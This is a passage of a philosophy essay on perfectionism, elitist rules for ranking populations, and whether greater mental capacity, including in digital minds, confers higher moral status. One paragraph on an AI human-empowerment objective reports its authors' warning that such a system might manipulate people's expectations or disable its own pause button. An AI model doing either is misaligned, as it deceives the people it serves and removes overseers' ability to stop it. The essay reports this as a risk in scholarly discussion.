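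That judgement suggests that perfectionists can't treat a proof or a machine's performance as valuable simply because it is impressive. It doesn't prove welfarism, because excellence might be good in itself, but only when a conscious being has it. On that view, the excellence of the scientist who ruins her life for a discovery could still have that value, since she is conscious.

Critics can also question where our admiration comes from. Rawls observes that people who pursue knowledge or create beautiful things usually benefit others, and he thinks this is why we single out such activities for praise. These activities also bring esteem, which most people want. If we have learned from childhood to praise scientists, we may keep admiring knowledge even when a philosopher tells us to ignore its uses.

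Usefulness explains why we value knowledge in medicine and engineering, but it explains less well why some people admire a hermit who solves a hard problem and burns the solution. Those people may be imagining how impressed they would be if they saw the solution. Even if we came to value knowledge because it was useful, we could still be right to value it for itself. But the explanation gives us some reason to trust our judgements less, especially when they favour the kinds of work that already carry prestige.

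Narrow perfectionists try to derive the excellences from human nature. In *Three Arguments for Perfectionism*, Dale Dorsey (2010) finds the main arguments for this view unconvincing. Perfectionists often begin by attacking theories that base welfare on pleasure or desire, but a plain list of goods avoids the same objections. The experience machine and the grass counter may therefore give a reason to put achievement on the list, but they don't show that it belongs there because of human nature.

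The appeal to human nature may also count the wrong traits as good. People characteristically bear grudges, deceive themselves and try to avoid effort. If exercising the will is good because the will is characteristically human, Bradford has to explain why bearing a grudge skillfully isn't good for the same reason. She could say that only the most fundamental capacities count, but she would have to identify them without asking which ones are worth developing, because that would be circular.

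### Comparisons between people

None of these cases compares the value of different people. Nozick and Crisp ask which life someone should choose for herself, and Rawls asks what is good for one man. Ross compares whole populations, but he doesn't say how evenly the knowledge is spread.

Suppose ten students have 10 units of knowledge each, and their school can distribute 10 more. It can give every student one unit or give all ten to the same student. Either way, the total rises from 100 to 110. Someone who weights every unit equally has no preference, while an elitist would give all ten to one student. Both think knowledge is good in itself, so the thought experiments can't settle their disagreement.

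Although Haydn is human and the oyster isn't, the soul is choosing which of them to be, not whose interests matter more. One can prefer Haydn's life without ignoring an oyster's pain. Kraut thinks that the best things in life are more fully available to adults than to children, but it would be absurd to conclude that adults may sacrifice children. To support that kind of conclusion, one would need a case in which the interests of different beings conflict, such as Nozick's separate example of superior beings.

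Nozick himself drew a more cautious lesson about animals from the experience machine. If people care about more than how their lives feel, we have to find out what else matters to them and whether it matters for animals too. Until then, he wrote, we can't reasonably claim that only animals' felt experiences limit what we may do to them.

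## Formal results on concentrating value in the best lives

In the example of the ten students, the school adds the same amount of knowledge however it divides the ten units. Real choices usually change the total too. For example, a university that spends its whole budget on one brilliant laboratory may end up with less knowledge overall. In such cases, we can work out what each rule for combining lives would require people to give up.

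Suppose ten people could live in any of three societies, and a single scale measures the excellence of each life. In society A, one person reaches 100 and the other nine reach 10. In B, all ten reach 30. In C, one person reaches 101 and the other nine are at 0.

| Rule | A | B | C | Best society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 190 | 300 | 101 | B |
| Average | 19 | 30 | 10.1 | B |
| Minimum | 10 | 30 | 0 | B |
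| Maximum (maximax) | 100 | 30 | 101 | C |
| Sum of squares | 10,900 | 9,000 | 10,201 | A |

Of the first four rules, only maximax ranks A above B. But it also ranks C above A, although nine people lose everything they had to raise the best life by one point. It would recommend the same sacrifice for a thousandth of a point. Hurka considered a gentler version for Nietzsche, which helps the second-best person once society can do nothing more for the best. This version also chooses C, because it compares the best lives first and considers the others only if those are tied.

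The sum of squares is one form of the elitist's weighted rule. It ranks A first, ahead of C, because the best person's extra point in C adds only 201 to the sum, while the other nine people's losses subtract 900. If the best life in A fell below 90, the rule would rank B above A. An elitist who prefers A to C can therefore adopt a weighted rule instead of maximax.

However, the weighted rule needs a better scale than maximax does. Squaring the scores makes sense only if a life scored at 100 has ten times the excellence of a life scored at 10. Maximax only requires identifying the best life, but a one-point error in measuring that life could make nine people lose everything.

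### Parfit and the best things in life

Lexical priority works like an Olympic medal table that ranks countries by gold medals first. One extra gold outweighs any number of silvers, but each extra silver still helps a country against others with the same number of golds. Giving each type of medal a fixed number of points could not reproduce this ranking, because enough silvers would always outscore a gold.

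The philosopher Derek Parfit used a similar idea to avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people at level 100 have a total welfare of one trillion. Two trillion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have twice as much. Anyone who ranks populations by total welfare has to say the second is better.

Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, argues that it is better for many people with a high quality of life to exist than for any number of people whose lives are much less good. On his view, each of the poorer lives adds some value, and this amount doesn't shrink as more lives are added, but their total value never matches that of the better lives. He imagines lives without art, science, deep love, friendship or achievement, and thinks no number of them could make up for the loss of these things.

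In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) distinguish two strengths of this claim. One good is strongly superior to another if any amount of the first is better than any amount of the second, which gives the first full lexical priority. It is weakly superior if *enough* of it is better than any amount of the other. Parfit needs only weak superiority, so he can deny that a single excellent life would be better than two trillion poor ones.

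Parfit also denies that caring greatly about quality makes someone an elitist. He uses "elitist" to mean someone who cares most about the best-off people, whereas his own view gives priority to the best things in life, whoever has them. The best things in a short life may be finer than anything in a long one, even if the person with the long life is better off overall.

This distinction is harder to maintain when only a few people have the best things. Parfit compares the world Alpha, where one group lives at level 200 and a million times as many people live at level 1, with world Y, where the same total number of people all live at level 2. Y has almost twice as much welfare and no inequality, but Parfit thinks Alpha is better because nobody in Y has any of the best things in life. He leaves open whether we ought to choose Y anyway. Still, anyone who ranks Alpha higher puts the excellence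 of one person in a million above a doubling of welfare for everyone else, as an elitist would.

Giving priority to the best things may not be enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. *Perfectionism and the Repugnant Conclusion* points out that a life can contain the best things and still be barely worth living, if it also contains enough suffering or frustration. For example, a vast population of tormented composers would have plenty of great music. A perfectionist who wants to rank it below a smaller, happier population needs a further claim about how much bad things count.

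### The objection from small steps

Most goods differ from one another by small degrees, which is a problem for lexical priority. Suppose there are a hundred grades of life, from excellent at 100 to barely worth living at 1, each only slightly worse than the one above, and that enough lives at grade 100 are better than any number at grade 1.

There must be a break somewhere on the scale, perhaps between grades 61 and 60, where enough lives at the higher grade are better than any number at the lower one, so that a tiny loss of quality outweighs any gain in quantity. Otherwise, some number of lives at 99 would be at least as good as any given number at 100, some larger number at 98 would be at least as good as those, and so on down to 1. Some number of lives at grade 1 would then be at least as good as the excellent lives, which contradicts the starting assumption.

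Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a general version of this result. They say it can be an argument against superiority, or a reason to think that superiority needn't involve a radical difference in value. Their earlier paper, *Millian Superiorities* (2005), made the break look less drastic, because the higher of the two neighbouring grades need only be weakly superior to the lower, so nobody would have to say that one life at 61 is better than a billion at 60.

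Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, shows that anyone who accepts weak superiority but denies strong superiority must reject Weak Independence. This is the plausible principle that if we replace part of a whole with something at least as good, the new whole is at least as good as the old one. Suppose three excellent lives are better than any number of dull ones (weak superiority), but a single excellent life is not (no strong superiority). Then some number of dull lives, say a thousand, is at least as good as one excellent life. If we replace the three excellent lives one at a time, Weak Independence implies that three thousand dull lives are at least as good as all three, which contradicts the first claim.

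So, given Weak Independence, a single excellent life must also be better than any number of dull ones. The series again has a drastic break, where one life at some grade is better than any number of lives at the grade just below.

A defender of lexical priority could reject Weak Independence. For example, if excellent lives matter because they keep an art alive, three musicians who can play together may be worth far more than three who cannot, and replacing them one at a time does not account for this. This reply is less persuasive if the value of each life does not depend on the others.

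Parfit rejects a different assumption, that if two things are not precisely equal in value, one must be better. A doctor's life might be neither better nor worse than a fairly successful writer's, and neither better nor worse than a slightly more successful writer's, even though the second writer's life is better than the first's. So "not worse than" can hold at each step of a series but not between its first and last members. Parfit can then say that a slight loss of quality with a huge gain in numbers makes a world neither better nor worse, but that many such changes together make it worse. This is coherent, but a critic may still wonder why adding billions of good lives never makes the world better when the loss of quality is barely noticeable.

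### Arrhenius's Non-Elitism condition

In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) gives an exact test that rules out extreme elitism about welfare. He numbers welfare levels so that x − 1 is the level just below x. His Non-Elitism condition then says:

*For any welfare levels x and y, where x − 1 is higher than y, there is a number n greater than zero such that n + 1 lives at level x − 1 are at least as good as one life at level x and n lives at level y. The same n must work whatever other lives we add to both sides, as long as their welfare lies between y and x inclusive, other things being equal.*

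If x is 100 and y is 10, the best-off person drops from 100 to 99, and n other people rise from 10 to 99. The condition requires only that for some n, perhaps a billion, their gains make up for her loss.

One other person is enough under the total rule, since 99 + 99 is more than 100 + 10, and under the sum of squares, since 99² + 99² (19,602) is more than 100² + 10² (10,100). The condition therefore permits the milder elitism of the sum of squares but rules out maximax, which ranks one life at 100 above any number of lives at 99.

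Arrhenius proves that no ranking of populations can satisfy Non-Elitism together with four other conditions:

- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** A slight benefit to one person doesn't justify reducing a large enough number of people from very high welfare to barely positive welfare.
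- **Weak Non-Sadism.** For some number of sufficiently bad lives, adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding the bad ones.
- **Weak Quality Addition.** Adding enough excellent lives to a population is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives and any number of lives barely worth living.

Non-Elitism matters in the proof because small steps add up. Once the person at 100 has come down to 99, everyone at 99 can come down to 98 if enough people rise from 10 to join them. Arrhenius shows that repeating this can bring any number of people down to any lower level, provided enough others rise to it from further below. For example, ten geniuses at 100 could end up at 11, along with a vast number of people who started at 10. According to the chart in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, five of his six impossibility theorems use Non-Elitism,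 a slightly more general version, or a weaker condition that follows from it.

Parfit discusses an argument that works similarly. It starts with a group of people at welfare level 100. Raising them to 101 and adding a million times as many people at 95 seems an improvement. Moving everyone to 99 then increases total welfare and removes the inequality. Repeating both steps eventually leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

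Parfit accepts the first step but denies that the second makes things better. He admits that this denial isn't plausible in itself, and defends it only as easier to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion. If he would say the same however many people rose from 95, he rejects Non-Elitism.

Anyone who rejects the condition has to accept that, in at least some circumstances, no number of people making enormous gains is sure to compensate for one very well-off person's slight loss. They don't have to say that the outcome with the loss and the gains is worse, since they can call the two outcomes incomparable, as Parfit does.

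A total utilitarian can keep Non-Elitism because she rejects Weak Quality Addition, but she must then say that enough lives barely worth living can make up for any amount of terrible suffering and for the loss of every excellent life. Maximax fails Non-Elitism but satisfies the other four conditions in their exact forms. This does little to recommend it, since under maximax it wouldn't matter if everyone except the best-off person were in agony.

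Some lexical views escape the theorem by denying that a finite series of slight differences connects every pair of welfare levels. If no such series connects muzak to Haydn, the theorem's step-by-step argument doesn't apply. But real choices involve risk, and the probability of an excellent life can fall by as little as we like. In *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, Thornley argues that versions of the theorems about risky choices also apply to these lexical views.

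### When maximax favours breadth

Maximax doesn't always recommend giving everything to a few people. The more people who get a chance to develop their abilities, the better the best of them is likely to be.

Suppose a society can give either 1,000 or 1,000,000 children a serious education, and their eventual excellence scores follow a normal distribution. The best child's expected score is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean with 1,000 children and about 4.9 with 1,000,000. Only about one child in 32,000 scores more than four standard deviations above the mean, so a group of 1,000 will probably contain none, while a group of 1,000,000 should contain about 30.

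The calculation assumes that the children's scores are independent and come from the same distribution. It also assumes that a place is as useful to a child when there are a million places as when there are 1,000, although a million places will usually cost more or spread the teaching more thinly. If concentrating the money on 1,000 children raised all their scores by more than about 1.6 standard deviations, the best life in the smaller group would be better than the best life in the larger one.

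A wide search gains even more if extreme talent is more common than the bell curve predicts, and less if everyone runs into the same ceiling. The benefit also grows slowly with the number of children searched. On a bell curve, searching a billion children instead of a million would raise the expected best score only to about 6.1 standard deviations above the mean.

Society may also be able to identify the most talented children before spending much on them. Under maximax, the best policy would then be to test every child cheaply and spend lavishly on training the most talented. This fits Bernal's point that nobody can tell which infants will become geniuses. Data on lost talent can help estimate how many gifted children societies overlook. But once the search was over, the other children would matter under maximax only for what they could contribute to the best lives.

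### A measure of power that favours the weak

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), the AI researchers Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose a theory of power with almost the opposite effect. They suggest designing AI systems to increase human power, while giving most weight to people who have little of it. By power they mean a person's ability to reach a wide range of goals. They call this ability essential for well-being, so they needn't think it is good in itself. A perfectionist who does think so could use the same formula.

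For each of many goals a person might have, the AI estimates how likely she would be to reach it if she pursued it, allowing for her mistakes, her habits and what she expects of other people. It doesn't try to guess what she actually wants. It then squares these probabilities and adds them up. The sum is roughly the number of goals she can reliably reach, or her effective options. The base-2 logarithm of this sum is her power in bits, so two goals she is certain to reach give one bit and eight give three.

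Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably bring about. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1² + 1² = 2 effective options. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different possible outcomes, she can get any one of the four outcomes with probability ½. That gives her 4 × (½)² = 1 effective option, or zero bits.

To combine people's power at a given moment, Heitzig and Potham in effect divide 1 by each person's number of effective options and add up the results. They try to make this sum as small as possible. If the scores for the three societies were numbers of options, A would have a sum of 1/100 + 9/10 = 0.91, and B would have 10/30, or about 0.33. Nobody can have zero options under this measure, but if the nine worst-off people in C had one option each, its sum would be about 9.01. B is therefore the best society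 by this measure, and C, which maximax ranks first, is the worst.

Raising one person's options from two to three reduces the sum by 1/6, while raising another's from 20 to 21 reduces it by only 1/420, so the first person's extra option counts 70 times as much. If a person with two options loses one, the sum rises by 1/2. Giving one other person with two options more of them cannot fully make up for this, however many she gains.

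The gains of just two other people can override this protection. If each goes from two options to five, the sum falls by 0.6, which more than makes up for the loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the formula from a set of axioms and prove a general limit. With an inequality-aversion setting of ξ, the gains of up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with two options can't make up for someone's loss of her last choice. At the 2025 setting of 1, this guarantee holds against the gains of only one other person. Protecting her against the gains of a million people would take a setting of about 20.

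The measure also assigns less power to people who make more mistakes. Someone offered six options with certain outcomes has 2.6 bits of power if she always chooses correctly, but only about 1.1 bits in one of Heitzig and Potham's models if she often chooses the wrong one. The AI would give the error-prone person priority because she has less power, but it would also offer her fewer options than it would offer a more reliable person. She may see the smaller choice as help, or as someone else deciding how much choice she can handle.

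In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment, a simulated robot shared a small grid with one simulated human, and a locked door blocked the human's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, without any information about where the human wanted to go. The experiment had only one human, so it couldn't test how the robot would divide power between people. Heitzig and Potham also warn that such a system might manipulate people's expectations of one another, or disable its own pause button if it estimated that people depended on it too much.

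The formula does not weight options by their worth, so a choice among eight breakfasts could give as many bits as a choice among eight careers. It also counts only human power, so a chimpanzee could lose all its options without changing the sum, unless the loss made it harder for some human to reach a goal.

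## Arguments over whether greater ability gives greater moral status

Heitzig and Potham count only human power, and someone might defend leaving out chimpanzees by pointing to what humans can do. We plan decades ahead, follow long arguments and hold one another to promises. Many people explain in this way why a human being has higher moral status than a dog. The explanation becomes awkward once we imagine beings whose abilities far exceed ours:

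1. Humans have higher moral status than dogs because they have greater mental capacities.
2. If greater capacities raise a being's status, much greater capacities would raise it further.
3. There could be beings whose capacities exceed ours by as much as ours exceed a dog's.
4. Such beings would have higher moral status than humans.

Few philosophers deny that beings with greater capacities than humans are possible. Anyone who wants to avoid concluding that these beings would have higher moral status than humans can deny that humans have higher status than dogs, attribute humans' higher status to something other than capacity, or say that capacity stops mattering above a certain level. Each reply has a drawback, which usually appears when we apply it to humans with severe cognitive disabilities.

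### Nozick's three ranks

Robert Nozick raised the problem in 1974, in the same book as the experience machine. He noticed that many people are utilitarians about animals and Kantians about humans. They think we may harm an animal if others gain more than it loses, but may not sacrifice a human being for such a gain. He then distinguished three ranks of moral status. Beings of the highest rank may not be sacrificed for anyone else's sake. Those of the middle rank may be sacrificed only for beings above them, and those of the lowest rank may be sacrificed even for their equals. If animals hold the lowest rank, humans could hold either of the other two.

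We can't tell from our ordinary judgements whether we think it is wrong to sacrifice people for the sake of any being, or only for the sake of other people. Almost everyone thinks a surgeon may not kill one patient to give his organs to five others, but the five are human too, so the judgement fits either ban. To find out which ban we accept, we have to imagine a superior being who needs the organs. Our own side loses in that case, which is a reason to trust our judgement a little less. But it isn't a reason to ignore it, since we wouldn't dismiss a dog's complaint, if it could make one, merely because the dog had something to lose.

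### Status as a multiplier

Shelly Kagan defends a detailed version of the hierarchical view in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). His opponents are people he calls unitarians. According to *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others* (2020), a review of the book, unitarians believe in a single moral status that people and animals share, so the same interest counts equally whoever has it. Kagan thinks the weight of an interest also depends on the status of the being that has it. As Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain his view, this status depends on various psychological attributes and potentials. In the simplest form:

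*moral weight of a benefit = size of the benefit × status of the being that receives it*

Suppose a lifeboat can reach either one superior being with status 5 or four humans with status 1 each, and everyone saved would gain 40 units of welfare. If welfare is multiplied by status, saving the superior being has a weight of 5 × 40 = 200 and saving the humans has a weight of 4 × 40 = 160, so the crew should leave the humans to drown. With five humans the weights would be equal, and with six the crew should save the humans. On a threshold view, all five beings have the same status, so the weights are 40 and 160 and the crew should save the four humans.

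The multiplier also applies to smaller losses. If the superior being stood to lose 10 units, a quarter of what its survival is worth to it, the loss would weigh 50, more than the 40 for a human's death. The crew should then let one human die to spare the superior being a serious but nonfatal setback.

Kagan doesn't regard this as a refutation. He thinks a being that exceeded us in the capacities that raise us above dogs would have a higher status than ours. But he doesn't want to rank ordinary humans against one another, as the multiplier would if it rose smoothly with ability. He suggests that moral rules people can follow need a small number of broad levels, with all ordinary persons on the same one. The mathematician then counts for no more than her neighbour, but their equality depends partly on convenience, so a society that could measure mental capacity easily and reliably would have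 less reason to keep the levels broad.

Nozick's ranks and Kagan's multiplier are different kinds of hierarchy. Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI*, distinguishes weight-based gradation, where every being has the same protections but some beings' protections count for more, from content-based gradation, where beings at different levels have different protections. Kagan's multiplier is weight-based, while Nozick's ranks are content-based, since a being of the highest rank has a protection that those beneath it lack entirely. On a purely weight-based view, enough humans can always outweigh one superior being. But if humans held Nozick's middle rank, perhaps no number of them could justify sacrificing a being above them.

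### McMahan on disability and enhancement

Jeff McMahan discussed severe disability and radical enhancement together in a 2009 article. In both cases, the assumption that capacity determines moral status seems to lead to conclusions that most people reject. Some humans will never have greater mental abilities than a dog, so the assumption seems to give them a dog's status. It also suggests that sufficiently enhanced humans would rank above the rest of us.

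If everybody above a certain threshold of ability has equal moral status, enhanced people gain no extra status by exceeding it. But humans with severe cognitive disabilities still fall below the threshold, unless we set it so low that many animals pass too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* surveys accounts of moral status and suggests that none has fully explained why infants and cognitively impaired humans have full status when most animals do not.

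Kagan argues that a being that could have been a person has somewhat higher moral status than one with the same abilities that could not. A woman with severe brain damage from birth could have been a person if the birth had gone well, while a dog, he thinks, could not. On this view, she has higher status than the dog, but not necessarily the same status as everyone else. Her status relative to other animals also depends on which possibilities count. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar (2012) imagines engineers giving a sheep the mental powers of a human person. If that possibility counts, ordinary sheep could become persons too.

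Agar also reports McMahan's reply to the argument that persons already have the highest possible status because they are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for others, and nothing can be more than inviolable. McMahan answers that inviolability comes in degrees. He thinks it would be acceptable to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to stop the reactor from destroying a nearby town. Sacrificing human beings is therefore very hard to justify, and sacrificing some other being could be even harder to justify.

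Suppose we may kill one innocent human to save at least 1,000 others, but not to save fewer. If the required number rises in proportion to status, it would take 5,000 human lives to justify killing a being with five times human status. Someone who could save 1,000 humans by killing it would have to let them die. Saving just 200 such beings, however, would justify killing a human.

### Rawls's range property

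In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls argues that everyone who can reason about justice and about their own good to a minimum degree is equally entitled to justice, even though some people reason better than others. He compares having this minimum ability to being inside a circle, which he calls a range property. Some points lie nearer the centre than others, but all points within the circle are equally inside it.

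Critics of the view that all beings above some threshold of mental capacity have equal moral status ask why the threshold should be where it is. A hypothetical scale of mental capacity might give a dog 20, humans 50 to 150 and a superior being 1,000. If the threshold is 50, a single point can separate a being with full status from one without it, while the 850 points between the cleverest human and the superior being make no difference to their status. We accept arbitrary lines for practical purposes, such as a voting age, because we need to draw one somewhere, but it's harder to accept that a being's moral importance could depend on such a line.

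Rawls has a good answer as far as justice is concerned. Someone with a minimal sense of justice can understand fair terms of cooperation and keep to them. If justice consists of terms that people could offer one another, anyone able to accept and honour them can be a party, just as a brilliant lawyer and a slow reader can both make a binding promise. On this view, extra skill at moral reasoning doesn't entitle anyone to better terms.

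The answer is less convincing for moral status in general. A dog can't agree to anything, but it would still be wrong to torture it. The answer also doesn't fully protect us from superior beings, who might have cooperative practices that we couldn't join.

Rawls counts an undeveloped capacity for moral personality, so his account of equality includes infants. He admitted that people who permanently lack this capacity may present a difficulty, and didn't try to resolve it. That leaves the equality of some humans without a defence, although Rawls assumed that the difficulty wouldn't undermine his account.

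### Buchanan's threshold of personhood

Allen Buchanan gives a similar defence, which Agar discusses. For Buchanan, a person is a being that can reason about what to do, hold others to account and be held to account. A being either has this capacity or lacks it, and how well it uses the capacity doesn't affect its status. Someone who gained more practical rationality would be an enhanced person, not a member of a higher moral category. Buchanan won't be convinced that a higher category could exist until somebody describes one, but he doesn't claim that the idea is incoherent.

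Agar accepts that ordinary variation in ability among humans makes no difference to moral status, but he argues that this leaves open whether much larger differences would. A language school may put all moderately good speakers of Spanish in its intermediate class, although some barely avoided the beginners' class and others just missed the advanced one. These differences don't count, but a large enough improvement still moves a student up. Agar calls this a weak threshold, as opposed to a strong one, beyond which no improvement of any size would matter. The equality we observe among humans is consistent with both, because nobody has yet met a being far beyond the human range.

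Nobody can describe the category of beings with higher moral status than persons, and Agar says we should expect this if a cognitive capacity defines it. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the main steps of the proof with pencil and paper. Similarly, if we really understood the reasoning that makes a being a post-person, his word for a being in this higher category, we could do some of it ourselves, however clumsily. We would then be post-persons too, though perhaps not very capable ones. Agar also thinks there is probably a status above ours.

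This explains how higher statuses could exist without our being able to describe them. It doesn't give much reason to believe in them, because we'd also be unable to describe a higher status if there weren't one. Agar therefore proposes that we defer to cognitively enhanced beings, as a moderately good student of mathematics defers to a better one. He admits that it still seems absurd to him that 0.99 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do.

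Deferring to enhanced beings about moral status is more dangerous than deferring to mathematicians about arithmetic, because enhanced beings would gain a great deal if they outranked us, while mathematicians gain nothing if 0.99 recurring equals 1. Agar asks us to defer only to enhanced beings who are sincere, but people who benefited from slavery often sincerely believed they were superior. Enhanced beings would be more persuasive if their conclusions went against their own interests.

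Buchanan draws the line for equal moral status at the capacity for accountability. This isn't simply arbitrary, because beings with this capacity can live together in ways that others can't. But his account, like Rawls's, makes it hard to explain why a human who will never be accountable to anyone is equal to other people.

### Equal status and stronger interests

David Wendler argued in 2023 that moral status doesn't come in degrees, because degrees would require properties that enhance status and there are none. If he is right, the consistency argument fails at its first step, since human intelligence doesn't give us higher status than dogs and superhuman intelligence wouldn't give a being higher status than us. His view also avoids drawing an arbitrary line between ordinary humans and humans with severe cognitive disabilities, because on his view neither reasoning nor accountability adds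 to status.

Defenders of this view still need a line between beings that have moral status and things that don't, and sentience is the most popular choice. *Moral Status*, a chapter in a book on bioethics, defends this choice on the grounds that moral status requires interests, only sentient beings have interests, and ignoring any being's interests is unjustified. A line between feeling something and feeling nothing is less arbitrary than one drawn at some point on a scale of reasoning ability, even if nobody knows exactly where sentience begins. But the chapter also says that only some beings with moral status have rights, so anyone defending its position must justify a second line as well.

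Most people would save a human from a burning house before a dog, and anyone who gives the two equal moral status has to explain why the human should come first. *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas, 2012) describes one explanation, David DeGrazia's Interests Model, on which all sentient beings have the same status but we owe more to those with more or stronger interests. The human normally has more to lose by dying, much as a young woman has more to lose than a man with a week to live, though neither person is more important.

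Equal status doesn't guarantee that humans would be safe from superior beings. Suppose everyone in the lifeboat case has status 1, but the superior being would gain 200 units by surviving because its life would be so long and rich. Its survival again counts for 200 units against 160 for the four humans, so the crew leaves the humans to drown, as it did under Kagan's multiplier. To justify saving them, we'd have to deny that the sizes of the benefits determine whom to rescue, for instance by giving each being an equal chance of rescue or by counting lives instead of units.

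The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale for a person with a severe cognitive disability. Under the Interests Model, she has equal status and her pain counts as fully as anyone's. But if knowledge, plans and achievements make survival more valuable, she may have less to lose by dying than the mathematician. Whether she does depends on the theory of welfare. If welfare is only a matter of how life feels, she might have more to lose, provided she's the more cheerful of the two.

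### Agar's warning and Douglas's reply

Agar thinks post-persons are possible and that it would be wrong to risk creating them. He describes them as especially needy in a moral sense, because their needs would take precedence over ours. We have no duty to create them, so we can avoid having to meet those needs by not doing so.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, calls the harm Agar fears a meta-harm, the harm of becoming more liable to permissible harm. At present, it is impermissible for scientists to kill one person in an experiment to find a cure for others. If post-persons existed, it might be permissible for them to use ordinary people in lethal experiments to develop their own medicines. An ordinary person would be worse off in this respect even if no one ever chose her for an experiment. Agar also expects ordinary people to be worse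 off overall, because beings with higher status have usually been bad for those below them. Rhesus monkeys, for instance, gain very little from the existence of humans.

Douglas replies that the comparison with monkeys is wrong because humans frequently mistreat animals, while Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us only in morally justified ways. A better comparison would be with monkeys that humans never wronged, and how well they would fare depends on how much compensation morality requires. If post-persons' experiments killed one ordinary person in 10,000, but their medical discoveries saved one in 100 from an early death, everyone's prospects would improve. But the people killed would get nothing, and those who believe that nobody may kill an innocent person for the general good wouldn't accept this trade-off on their behalf.

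Douglas's reply also depends heavily on the assumption that post-persons would behave justly. That's fair in a reply to Agar, who assumes it too, but people deciding whether to create such beings couldn't rely on it, any more than they could rely on Faggella's successor to be as worthy as it claimed.

Even if ordinary people did lose overall, Douglas thinks the richness of post-persons' lives could outweigh the loss. He imagines a world with all the animals that exist now but no persons. A godlike observer can create persons, who will often have rich and fulfilling lives but will make the other animals worse off. It isn't clear that creating them would be wrong. By analogy, it might be permissible to create post-persons even if doing so made us somewhat worse off.

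The judgement is easier for the observer in Douglas's example, who belongs to neither group. A human government, however, would be choosing to burden its own citizens for the sake of beings that don't yet exist. Many people think a government has special duties to those already in its care, and Bostrom's principle that human beings are not disposable would also count against the choice. How large a burden the new lives could justify also depends partly on one's theory of value. Perfectionists who value great knowledge wherever it occurs have a reason to create post-persons, which people concerned only with the welfare of existing people don't share.

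Douglas adds that existing people might become post-persons. If they kept their identity, they would benefit from the change, partly because it would be harder to justify sacrificing them. This strengthens the case for offering enhancement to everyone. If only the rich could afford it, those left unenhanced would bear all the new liability to harm.

In *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (2020), Jesse Gray doubts that enhancement would strengthen anyone's claims. Gray argues that new technology would probably give enhanced people direct control over their mental states, and that our lack of such control contributes greatly to our sense of vulnerability. A person who can switch off her own pain does seem to have little claim on a hospital's last dose of morphine, but it's less obvious that she has a weaker claim not to be killed.

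### Digital minds with stronger claims than ours

Shulman and Bostrom apply these questions to digital minds, meaning AI systems with conscious experiences, desires and the capacity to reason. They distinguish two ways such a mind could have a stronger claim than a human. A super-beneficiary is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being. A super-patient has superhuman moral status, so its interests count for more even when they're no stronger than ours. In the lifeboat example, the being that gains 200 units is a super-beneficiary, and the being with status 5 is a super-patient.

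The distinction matters because rejecting the hierarchical view rules out only super-patients. People who reject it often feel they've dealt with the problem, but they may still have to yield to super-beneficiaries. Nozick's utility monster is roughly a super-beneficiary. It gains far more from each sacrifice than others lose, so utilitarianism seems to require everyone to make sacrifices for it. Shulman and Bostrom think most other reasonable moral views also face the problem to some degree. Even if nobody may take what belongs to humans, digital minds could have stronger claims to public aid and natural resources.

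"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Some require only cheap computing. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it could support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human one could experience a thousand years in one calendar year. Other ways depend on a particular theory of welfare. If welfare consists of satisfied preferences, engineers could build minds whose only desire is for someone to press a red button once.

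The list also includes excellence. Shulman and Bostrom mention an account of achievement by Hurka and John Tasioulas that, like Hurka's scoring system for goals, favours elaborate hierarchies of plans. A digital mind that never lost motivation or attention could pursue far more elaborate projects than any person. Machines might therefore surpass us in achievement as well as pleasure, which would weaken any defence of humanity's place based on our achievements.

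The size of a mind matters for similar reasons. If welfare rises more slowly than the resources needed to build a larger mind, the most efficient policy is to build vast numbers of tiny minds. If it rises faster, the most efficient policy is to concentrate resources in a few giant ones. The second policy would look elitist, but it would follow from adding up welfare without giving extra weight to the best-off. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of exactly human size were the most efficient.

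*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that the paper it responds to seems to conflate claims about individuals with claims about groups. That paper lists fast reproduction as one of nine ways digital minds could get more welfare from resources, but a being doesn't get more welfare from its own resources by having many copies. A billion digital minds with ordinary human needs could outvote humanity without any one of them mattering more than a human being. That would be a serious but familiar political problem, since large populations already outvote small ones, and it wouldn't be evidence that superior beings are possible.

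Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, a utilitarian would consider the result about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world so much wealthier. This looks attractive to anyone unsure which moral theory is right. Making the arrangement last would be harder, since the super-beneficiaries would be richer and more capable and could change their minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that support the arrangement, but they ask whether it's acceptable to engineer a being's preferences so that it consents.

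### Schwitzgebel on superhuman AI

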